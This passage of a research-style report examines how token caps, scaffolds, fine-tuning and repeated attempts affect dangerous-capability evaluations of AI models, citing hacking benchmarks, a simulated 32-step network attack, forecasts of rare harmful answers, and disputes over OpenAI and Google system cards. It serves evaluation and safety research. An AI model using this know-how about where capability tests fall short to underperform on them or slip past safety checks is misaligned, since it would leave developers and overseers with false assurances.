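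McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if the last doubling of the budget raised its score by at least 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. All ten models passed this low bar on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so those scores are only lower bounds. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

Every model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call throughout, so the gains in the table came from letting the scaffold run longer. A per-call declaration like Caparelli Piochi's would not include how long the scaffold ran.

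Newer models gained more from large budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its success at the largest budget was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model beat every older one. The correlation between release date and how steeply success rose with budget was also 0.94. Newer models usually began to succeed at smaller budgets too, and on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis they solved tasks with fewer tokens. The same cap therefore permits more capability with each new model, and a developer can't carry the safety claim over without testing again. If users have larger budgets than the test used, a test budget that was enough for the last model may also miss more of the new model's capability.

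Outsiders often can't check whether a test matched a given inference cap. The researchers collected 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, including developers' own reports. Of these, 42 stated no token budget, and only four stated a cost limit. Most of the scores come from ordinary capability benchmarks, and developers may document their dangerous-capability tests more carefully.

### Whether the model knows it is right

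In the condition without feedback, the software confirmed that it had saved each answer but did not indicate whether the answer was right. In both conditions the model could answer again, up to 999 times, and the researchers scored its best answer.

Letting models answer again raised success on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks. The models had the same token limit with and without feedback, so the 16-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam came from the information in the feedback, which a token cap does not limit.

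Evaluators therefore have to decide what a real user would know. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, so feedback is realistic for hacking, and AISI gave it in its capture-the-flag tests. Someone with a hard chemistry question and no answer key is closer to the condition without feedback. Even that condition is generous, because it scores the model's best answer, which the user couldn't pick out without an answer key. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer instead, success fell on most benchmarks.

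Another result poses a problem for matched testing. To save money, the software ended an attempt when another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 98% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, and the rest reached the limit of 5 million tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts reached the limit of 10 million tokens.

An evaluator could truthfully report a limit of 5 million tokens per question even if most attempts stopped well short of it. A user whose model got stuck could suggest a new approach and use the remaining tokens. Early stopping may have caused some of the plateaus on Humanity's Last Exam, since scores can't rise after the attempts have stopped. A safety report would be easier to judge if it gave the number of tokens each attempt used as well as the limit.

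### One long attempt or ten short ones

A user with 5 million tokens can use them for one long attempt at a task or for ten attempts of 500,000 each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices by reanalysing the attempts they already had. They divided the total token budget equally among the attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One attempt | Ten attempts |
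|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, evaluators who gave a model one attempt of 5 million tokens at each question would report a score of 42%. A user capped at 5 million tokens per question could split them across ten attempts and reach 61%. The test budget equals the cap and the user stays within it, so the 19-point difference is part of the elicitation gap. Evaluators can close this part of the gap by dividing the budget in several ways and reporting the highest score, often without new runs.

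The 61% assumes that the user can recognise the right answer among ten. The paper mentions a small pilot in which a language model chose the best answer and recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. Grading errors do not seem to explain the 61%. A language model graded the answers, and two stronger models that checked a sample found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

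The HealthBench gain, from 50% to 78%, is less convincing. Grades were noisy, and for this comparison an attempt passed if it scored above 0.38, the median. The researchers argue that grading errors cancel out because they raised scores about as often as they lowered them. That is true for an average, but not when one pass in ten attempts is enough, because ten attempts have more chances of a lucky grade than one. Lucky grades probably account for some of the gain.

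Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt gets enough tokens to make progress. A single run did better than ten attempts until the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

The newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. One long run may still be an inadequate test, however, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that larger budgets favour more parallel sessions. On a packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355, so evaluators who tried only one and ten would have missed the best of the three. On the usual scale for Elo, the rating system used in chess, those leads mean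 winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

McFadyen's team did not include the hacking tasks in this comparison, for which they had only five attempts per task, all with feedback. The effect of splitting a fixed budget is therefore still unknown for hacking, the domain where a cap looks most useful. Giving a user the full budget for every attempt is a separate case, because the total compute then grows with the number of attempts.

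### Time horizons and a 32-step attack

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks evaluators choose, so AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

In July, AISI estimated the time horizon for hacking tasks at two token budgets. The frontier horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at 8 hours. Evaluators testing at 2.5 million tokens would have placed the frontier well below it. If the developer also capped users at 2.5 million tokens per task, that result would have fairly described what they could do with the same scaffold. If it let them buy 50 million, they would have been past the threshold.

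The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. Just over a third of the task times came from timing experts, and the rest were estimates. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The evidence supports the direction of the change much better than the exact figure.

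AISI uses the low limit so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. For models released over the past year, the frontier also rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tracked only the low-limit trend would therefore expect its models to reach its threshold later than they would for users with higher limits.

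The clearest example of a token budget determining the result is *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

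If evaluators had stopped at 10 million tokens, they would have seen partial progress and reported that no model could complete the attack. If users were also capped at 10 million tokens per task, that report would have been correct for a single run with AISI's scaffold. If users were allowed 100 million, they could have completed the attack about three times in ten. The partial progress might have warned the evaluators, but they would have had to guess how much further the models could go with more tokens.

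Even a model that can finish the attack could fail all of its long runs. For three of the models, AISI made 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. A model that finishes the attack 30% of the time would fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and its other simulated network, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the improvement on *The Last Ones* was more than luck, but no model had completed *Cooling Tower* before. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before 100 million tokens, whereas the April version was still improving at that point. A model that its developer updates after the test needs a new test, even if its name and the cap stay the same.

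These experiments are an uncertain measure of real danger. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company could be harder to attack. But AISI used a simple scaffold, and a skilled attacker might do better with the same budget. None of the seven benchmarks in the June study measures whether a model can help with biological weapons. The medical questions may be the closest, but a flat curve on clinical advice is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a long laboratory project.

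### Choosing a cap from human working time

If a provider could predict how many tokens a dangerous task needs, it could set a cap below that number before paying for a full set of tests. AISI found that the tokens needed rise with the time a human expert would take, which might help with that prediction. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any model used in a successful attempt with the expert's time. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task would multiply the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2.

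*The Last Ones* gives a rough starting point of 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work. If hacking tasks of other lengths followed the same trend, a 4-hour task would need between 6 million and 10 million tokens. A provider worried about 4-hour tasks would consider caps below 6 million, while one worried only about 20-hour tasks could allow a much higher cap.

The estimate is loose, though. AISI's own round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a power of 1.0 would multiply the tokens by 60, but in the round figures the increase is closer to 1,000. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, so a provider would need the data for those tasks.

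The newest models have completed some long tasks with far fewer tokens than the same line predicts. The line predicts that an 8-hour task takes between 12 million and 16 million tokens. AISI found that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in its suite on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. A provider that had relied on the line to keep users from completing such tasks would have set its cap about five times too high. A provider can use human working time to decide which caps to test, but it would still have to run each new model at the cap it chose.

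## Experiments and forecasts on gains that need no higher cap

Even if evaluators test every new model at its cap, users can get better results without exceeding the cap on any task. They may find a better scaffold, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) or try the same task many times. With enough users, someone may also succeed at a task the model rarely completes. A sceptic could conclude that matching the test budget to the cap only moves the uncertainty from compute to these other factors. The strength of this objection depends partly on how large the other gains are.

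### Better scaffolds and prompts

People were getting more out of finished models well before the first reasoning models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, showing it solved examples or choosing among several of its answers. It compared the techniques by how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. A gain of 5 means that a model with the technique does as well as a model with five times the training compute does without it. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20.

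Some of these techniques add nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiply it. The table lists six examples, each with its gain on a benchmark that suits it.

| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and similar tools | over 20 | 1 |
| Training a model to look things up on the web | over 13 | 1 |
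| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | 10 |
| An agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | over 10 | about 80 |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 200 |

A user near the cap could still benefit from any of the first three. The checker would need 200 times the tokens, so a cap would block it unless each answer was very short.

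Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so evaluators now get some of these gains when they test a model.

Recent experiments have produced different results on how much the scaffold still matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that call for web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces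 it to 14. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points.

The scaffold's design may not explain all 28 points. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, and the three had no common token limit, so a higher score could partly reflect higher token use.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives some evidence for the prediction. Published coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer can't count on the gap closing as models improve.

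On coding tasks, the scaffold often seems to make little difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on tasks that involve fixing real software. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores varied by chance. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

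There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with one DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. It was 8 to 9 points behind both rivals with a Qwen model on the larger set, probably in part because it doesn't prompt a model to continue a reply that reaches the length limit.

Two other comparisons on coding tasks also show that the scaffold's effect is uneven. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), with three models and 642 tasks, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, though one model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point difference between two scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5. Chance may account for some of that gap, since Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten runs of the same setup differed by up to 6 points.

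In the earlier example, the model scored 5% at a cap of 2 million tokens and the threshold was 20%. The developer's claim would still hold if a new scaffold added 5 points, but not if it added 28. Hacking and biological work may not resemble either benchmark, so the developer would have to try several scaffolds on its own dangerous-capability tasks.

### Scaffolds under an equal token limit

Most of these comparisons let scaffolds spend different amounts, which can hide differences in token efficiency. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that scaffolds running the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points in success rate but by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. Under a cap, a less efficient scaffold may run out of tokens before it finishes, whereas without one the extra tokens only raise the bill.

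Liu and Han estimated the effect from finished runs of the DeepSeek model. They counted a run as a failure if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens, the median for the three scaffolds together.

| Scaffold | Success with no token budget | Success within about 7,900 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 33.7% |

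The difference grew from 0.2 points to almost 20. Evaluators using mini-SWE-agent at this limit would have reported 34%, while a user with Claude Code could have reached 54%. The true difference may be smaller, because Liu and Han did not rerun the agents under the limit, and an agent told it had few tokens left might have used them more efficiently.

With a generous cap, the three scaffolds would again have scored about the same. This is the opposite of the tennis-club example, where the better scaffold's advantage grew with the budget. Evaluators who test at a tight cap should therefore include the scaffold that uses the fewest tokens, even if it has no advantage in ordinary use.

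In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) fixed budgets in advance for four open models small enough to run locally. Their scaffold checks that the required files exist and work before it accepts a model's claim to have finished. Across 18 tasks per model, it averaged 0.886 out of 1, against 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for three existing scaffolds. With the smallest model, it scored 0.821 and the best existing scaffold scored 0.271.

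That model usually gave up within two minutes in the other scaffolds, although it had at least 90 minutes. A scaffold that made it keep working helped, but a bigger budget would hardly have done so. In a separate test, switching off five of Mingbird's checks lowered its score by 0.152. These results probably overstate what a new scaffold would add to a frontier model, because Wang and Huang were testing their own product against scaffolds designed for large models.

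*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a fixed amount of computing. The limit was 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The agent used an open model and solved 58% of a set of high-school hacking puzzles in a single attempt. In the best strategy, the model read the record of each failed attempt, rewrote its own instructions and started again. This raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

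The 8 hours were a total for the whole exercise, not a cap on each task, and some of the gain came from having more attempts. But rewriting the instructions worked better than repeating the attempt unchanged, and each rewrite needed only one extra model call. Running a frontier model in several scaffolds under the same enforced token cap would give a better estimate of the elicitation gap, but no one seems to have done this yet.

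### Users who train the model further

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. A per-task cap doesn't limit this, because the training happens before the task begins. Wei and colleagues likewise distinguish the compute an attacker uses to improve an agent in advance from the compute the agent uses on the target. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

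Such gains may also need very little training data. Wei and colleagues had their agent attempt 54 practice puzzles once each and kept the 33 successful trajectories. They trained the model on these for five passes, using no solutions from people or a stronger model. The trained model did better than the original on 36 new puzzles, whether it had one attempt or several.

With ten passes, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice puzzles, but its attempts became more alike. It therefore gained less from further attempts and fell behind when it had many. An evaluator who scored only first attempts might misjudge which version is more dangerous.

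Gains from fine-tuning can also depend on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost as much as 29 points in another. Evaluators who fine-tune a model and then test it in their usual scaffold could miss most of the improvement if the training trajectories came from a different one.

OpenAI tried to measure this gap before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and train. It fine-tuned a version for hacking and tested it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this version performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and stayed below the company's "High" threshold, but it describes the scores as likely lower bounds because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

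A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can also withhold fine-tuning until it has tested a fine-tuned version at the cap. If it offers fine-tuning after testing only the original model, users can run models that it hasn't tested, even though the inference budget is the same as in testing.

### Ten attempts at the same task

A cap on each attempt does not limit the number of attempts, and a user who can recognise success needs only one attempt to succeed. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

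The problem is worse if evaluators have seen no successes, because they don't know whether the true rate is 5%. The table shows the highest success rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, and what ten independent attempts would achieve at that rate. The costs assume $10 per run, AISI's average for hacking attempts of up to 50 million tokens.

| Result for one task | Highest true rate | Chance of a success in ten attempts | Cost of the test |
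|---|---|---|---|
| No success in 5 runs | 45% | over 99% | $50 |
| No success in 20 runs | 13.9% | 78% | $200 |
| No success in 60 runs | 4.9% | 39% | $600 |
| No success in 299 runs | 1.0% | 9.5% | $2,990 |
| No success in 584 runs | 0.5% | 5.0% | $5,840 |

Five failures on a task provide almost no evidence about whether a user who tries ten times would succeed. To show that such a user would succeed less than 5% of the time, evaluators would need 584 failures in a row on that task. Doing this for all 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $415,000.

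But real attempts are not independent. They share a model, a scaffold and a task, so whatever made one fail may well make the next fail too. Suppose a model scores 5% on a set of 20 tasks. It might have a 5% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts at each would solve about eight of them. Or it might always solve one task and never the other 19, and ten attempts at each would still solve only one. One run per task can't distinguish between these cases.

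Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that coding is closer to the second case. Their models solved between about 20% and 80% of the hardest tasks. If a model had had the same chance of solving every task, two runs would have disagreed on roughly 30% to 50% of them. Two runs typically disagreed on 13%, so for most tasks, a given model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, far more than differences between models or scaffolds.

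A calculation that treats attempts as independent and applies a benchmark's average success rate to every task should therefore overestimate how much extra attempts help. Wei and colleagues saw diminishing returns on three sets of hacking puzzles. The model solves the easier puzzles in the first few attempts, and most of the rest are too hard for it.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than they would if they were independent, provided the model uses the results of earlier ones. Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, which changed its chance of success each time, so the usual formula for repeated attempts no longer applied. Evaluators who run the same prompt ten times would miss this improvement. Ten capped attempts that build on one another also start to resemble one attempt with ten times the budget, and whether they exceed the cap depends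 on how the provider defines a task.

The target may limit repeated attempts even if the provider does not. Wei and colleagues contrast a program that an attacker can study and retry without limit on their own computer with a login page that locks an account after several failures. For targets like the program, they recommend raising the number of attempts until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence of this. For targets like the login page, the single-attempt score is more relevant because the attacker may get only one real chance.

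A user can also divide a large piece of work among many small requests, none of which comes near the cap.

### Rare successes among very many users

A test that makes a few hundred attempts can miss something that happens once in 10,000. If 10,000 people each try a task once, and the model has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, about ten will succeed. Evaluators who make 60 attempts at the same task would see no successes 94% of the time.

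Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such rare events from a small test. They mainly studied whether a model would give out instructions for dangerous chemicals or biological substances that it normally withholds. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries like those that users will send.
2. For each query, measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. This is often tiny but rarely zero.
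3. Take the ten highest probabilities and measure how quickly they rise from the tenth to the first.
4. Extend that trend to the number of queries expected after release.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the tenth most dangerous works with probability 1 in 100,000, or 10^−5, and the most dangerous with probability 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3. Making the queries ten times rarer therefore shrinks the exponent from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If the trend continues, the exponent for the worst query in 10,000 is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, a probability of 1.6%. For the worst in 100,000 it is 1.08, or 8.3%, so a developer who saw nothing worse than 1 in 1,000 during testing should expect some user to send a query that works about one time in twelve.

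In symbols, if p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n queries, the method assumes that

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

for two constants c and k. On a suitable scale this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar rare events, gives a reason to expect a line of this kind.

To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small groups of them to predict the worst query in larger groups. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% came that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

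Underestimating the risk is worse for safety than overestimating it, and Jones and colleagues warn that it could give developers a false sense of security. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the worst ones.

Evaluators could apply the same idea to capability by replacing the queries with different ways of using the model. Each combination of prompt and scaffold has its own success rate under the cap, and the best of 10,000 users' combinations will probably beat the best of the evaluators' ten. Evaluators could roughly estimate part of the elicitation gap by measuring how their best results improve as they try more combinations, then extrapolating the trend.

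It would be far more expensive, though. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular answer, which takes a single pass through the model. That shortcut doesn't work for an agent that can complete a task in thousands of ways. Running each of 1,000 combinations 100 times at $10 a run would cost $1 million, and 100 runs could not reliably detect success rates much below 1%. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers instead, the paper's forecasts of whether the worst query would work more than half the time were right three times in four.

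The method also assumes that users' queries resemble those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's replies would break this assumption, as would a scaffold invented after release. A forecast based on today's scaffolds can estimate the gains from chance successes over many attempts, but not the gains from new ideas.

### Whether the uncertainty has only moved

A user without a cap can also adopt a new scaffold, fine-tune the model or try ten times, and can use more inference on each attempt. The cap creates none of these sources of uncertainty and removes the uncertainty about what more inference per attempt would achieve, so it reduces the total uncertainty rather than shifting it elsewhere, unless users can get around the cap.

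A cap also limits some of the other gains, such as those in Davidson and colleagues' review that need 80 or 200 times the tokens, but it can make the rest cheaper to study. At AISI's cost per token, testing five scaffolds at a cap of 10 million tokens would cost the same as testing one at a cap of 50 million.

Liu and Han's equal-budget result complicates this reply but does not refute it. A tight cap can make the choice of scaffold matter more, so the developer may need a wider margin for elicitation than it would under a generous one. But the user with the most efficient scaffold would do at least as well with no cap. The cap still lowers the most that anyone can achieve, even if it makes that maximum harder to estimate.

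The reply is weaker if passing a matched test makes people less careful. In the worked case, one company allows 50 million tokens per task. Its model scores 30%, which is over the threshold, so the company has to add stronger safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse. A second company caps users at 2 million tokens, and its model scores 5%, so it leaves the safeguards out. If someone then finds a scaffold that adds 16 points, the second company's users reach 21% without being monitored. The first company's users may reach a higher figure, but the company has some chance of catching misuse. Its model could therefore be safer, depending on how well the monitoring works.

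The cap gave the second company its reason to leave out the monitoring, though it did not cause the new scaffold. A comparison that holds everything else constant would not show the cap's effect on monitoring. If the company had kept the monitoring, its users would have had less capability and the company would have had the same chance of catching them.

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether developers behave this way. Some policies already call for more than a matched budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools in its tests, and to allow for the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The review scores that part of the policy at 75% and recommends more detail about those resources. A company could easily neglect such a vague commitment once it could point to an exact match between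 two token counts.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for later improvements, which in effect lowers the threshold. If the threshold were 20%, a 5-point buffer for better scaffolds would mean adding protections at 15%. A 28-point buffer, matching the largest difference Starace found, would lower the threshold below zero, so the developer would have to add protections whatever the model scored. The gain from better scaffolds is probably smaller for a model that fails almost every task, but the developer would have to show that on its own tasks before relying on the cap.

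## Released systems: the budgets tested and the budgets on sale

A developer that adds a safety buffer has to measure it from a test of the product it sells. The public evidence on whether companies do this comes mostly from system cards or model cards, the reports they publish with a new model. Readers can sometimes learn from a card that a company sells a setting it did not test, but not whether that setting made anything dangerous possible, because the card has no test result for it. In three disputes since late 2024, critics accused a developer of such a mismatch, and in two of them the model itself also seems to have changed.

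### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1, the full version of its first reasoning model, on 5 December 2024. Its system card from that day (OpenAI, 2024) reports a test on more than a hundred capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The model had 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a single success counted as solving the task. OpenAI did not state a token limit.

The tested model solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional tasks. O1-preview, the early version released in September, did better, solving 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview's better instruction-following and rated both models "Low" for hacking risk.

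*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes an explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon wrote that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training finished, and that the released o1 was better. Roon said OpenAI had not rerun them because of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had checked a weaker model for dangerous capabilities and published the results under the stronger model's name. He asked the company which parts of the card applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

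OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card on 19 December. It had run its content-safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, on the released version, but its dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final" version. The two versions shared a base model, and the released one was better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the dangerous-capability results still applied.

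This answers part of the criticism. Mowshowitz had thought the refusal tests also used the earlier version, and the original card called the tested model "near-final" but did not explain what had changed since. But the explanation makes the hacking result harder to rely on. OpenAI had blamed the low scores on weak instruction-following, which it then improved, so the released o1 would probably have scored higher on the same test with 60 rounds. If it had caught up with o1-preview, it would have solved 25% of the college tasks instead of 13%. OpenAI rated o1-preview "Low" as well, so that alone would not have changed the rating.

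Matching the test budget to a cap would not have prevented this, because matched testing depends on evaluators and users having the same model. OpenAI also launched an improved version of o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover. Customers were already using this third version by the time the company explained which one it had tested.

The budget may have mattered less, since AISI and Irregular found that older models rarely gained much from a larger one. Still, sixty rounds is far fewer than the 1,000 turns that Irregular allowed a year later, and OpenAI listed "longer rollouts" (longer attempts) among the things that might reveal more than its tests had.

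For o1, elicitation looks like the bigger problem. OpenAI's card includes results from METR, which tested an earlier checkpoint on multi-step tasks. In a simple scaffold, the model did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public. In an adapted scaffold that chose among six options at each step, it did about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still thought around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools.

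OpenAI also began selling o1 pro that December, a mode that uses more compute on each answer. The two versions named in the revised card do not include o1 pro, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether any of the tests covered it.

### "Pro" modes sold on a tested model

Later models drew the same complaint. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking operations. They could find no public safety tests of it.

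They later added, as a correction, that OpenAI's Pro modes had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, in 2025, and were probably the Thinking models with extra scaffolding. But they kept their main point, that the system customers buy can do more than the model alone. OpenAI seems to agree, judging by its prices. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Pro cost $30 and $180. Pro was 12 times as expensive per token, though price is only a rough guide to compute.

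OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 Thinking with "parallel test time compute", which means the model works on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI considered the safety results for Thinking "strong proxies" for Pro, so it did not rerun those tests.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those evaluations on Pro too. Its reasons, in a passage of the card that Mahajan's post quotes, were that parallel compute can raise scores further and that Thinking was already near the "High" threshold in that domain. As a precaution, it also treated GPT-5 Thinking as "High" in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

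That rule is sensible because extra compute matters to an inability claim only if it could raise the model's score past the threshold. In the worked case, success rose by 17.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a mode that used 12 times the compute would add about 19 points. That would be enough to push a model past a threshold 10 points away, but not one 40 points away. To apply the rule, though, the company needs a rough estimate of how quickly success rises with compute, which it can get only by testing the model at more than one budget.

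A commenter on the post suggested a stronger defence. If the tests show that the ordinary model is safe even when a malicious user builds a scaffold around it, OpenAI's own scaffold can't make it unsafe, since a user could already get close to Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

The defence works only if the evaluators allowed for scaffolds that spend as much as Pro does. In o1's hacking tests they partly did so, because any success in 12 attempts counted. A mode that made 12 separate attempts of the same length and chose one could not beat that score. If evaluators had scored only one answer to each question, they would have learned little about such a mode. In AISI's study, for example, splitting the budget into ten attempts added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

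Mahajan and his co-author have little evidence of how much Pro adds. They noticed the problem after they accidentally spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. They report "quite a high uplift" but give no score for Thinking. Their table for GPT-5.4 Pro compares it with Google and Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how far Pro was ahead of Thinking either.

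They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests cover every model on its servers, including this one. If they are right, the filters made it unnecessary to show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The missing tests still left outsiders with an outdated picture of what the best available system could do.

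OpenAI stated the policy more fully with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the Pro setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* accepted this as fine in most cases, although it described Pro as the same model with "vastly larger allocations of compute".

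### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google sells a similar mode called Deep Think, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional setting that improves complex problem-solving at inference time. The same month, the company published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers hacking, manipulation, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels".

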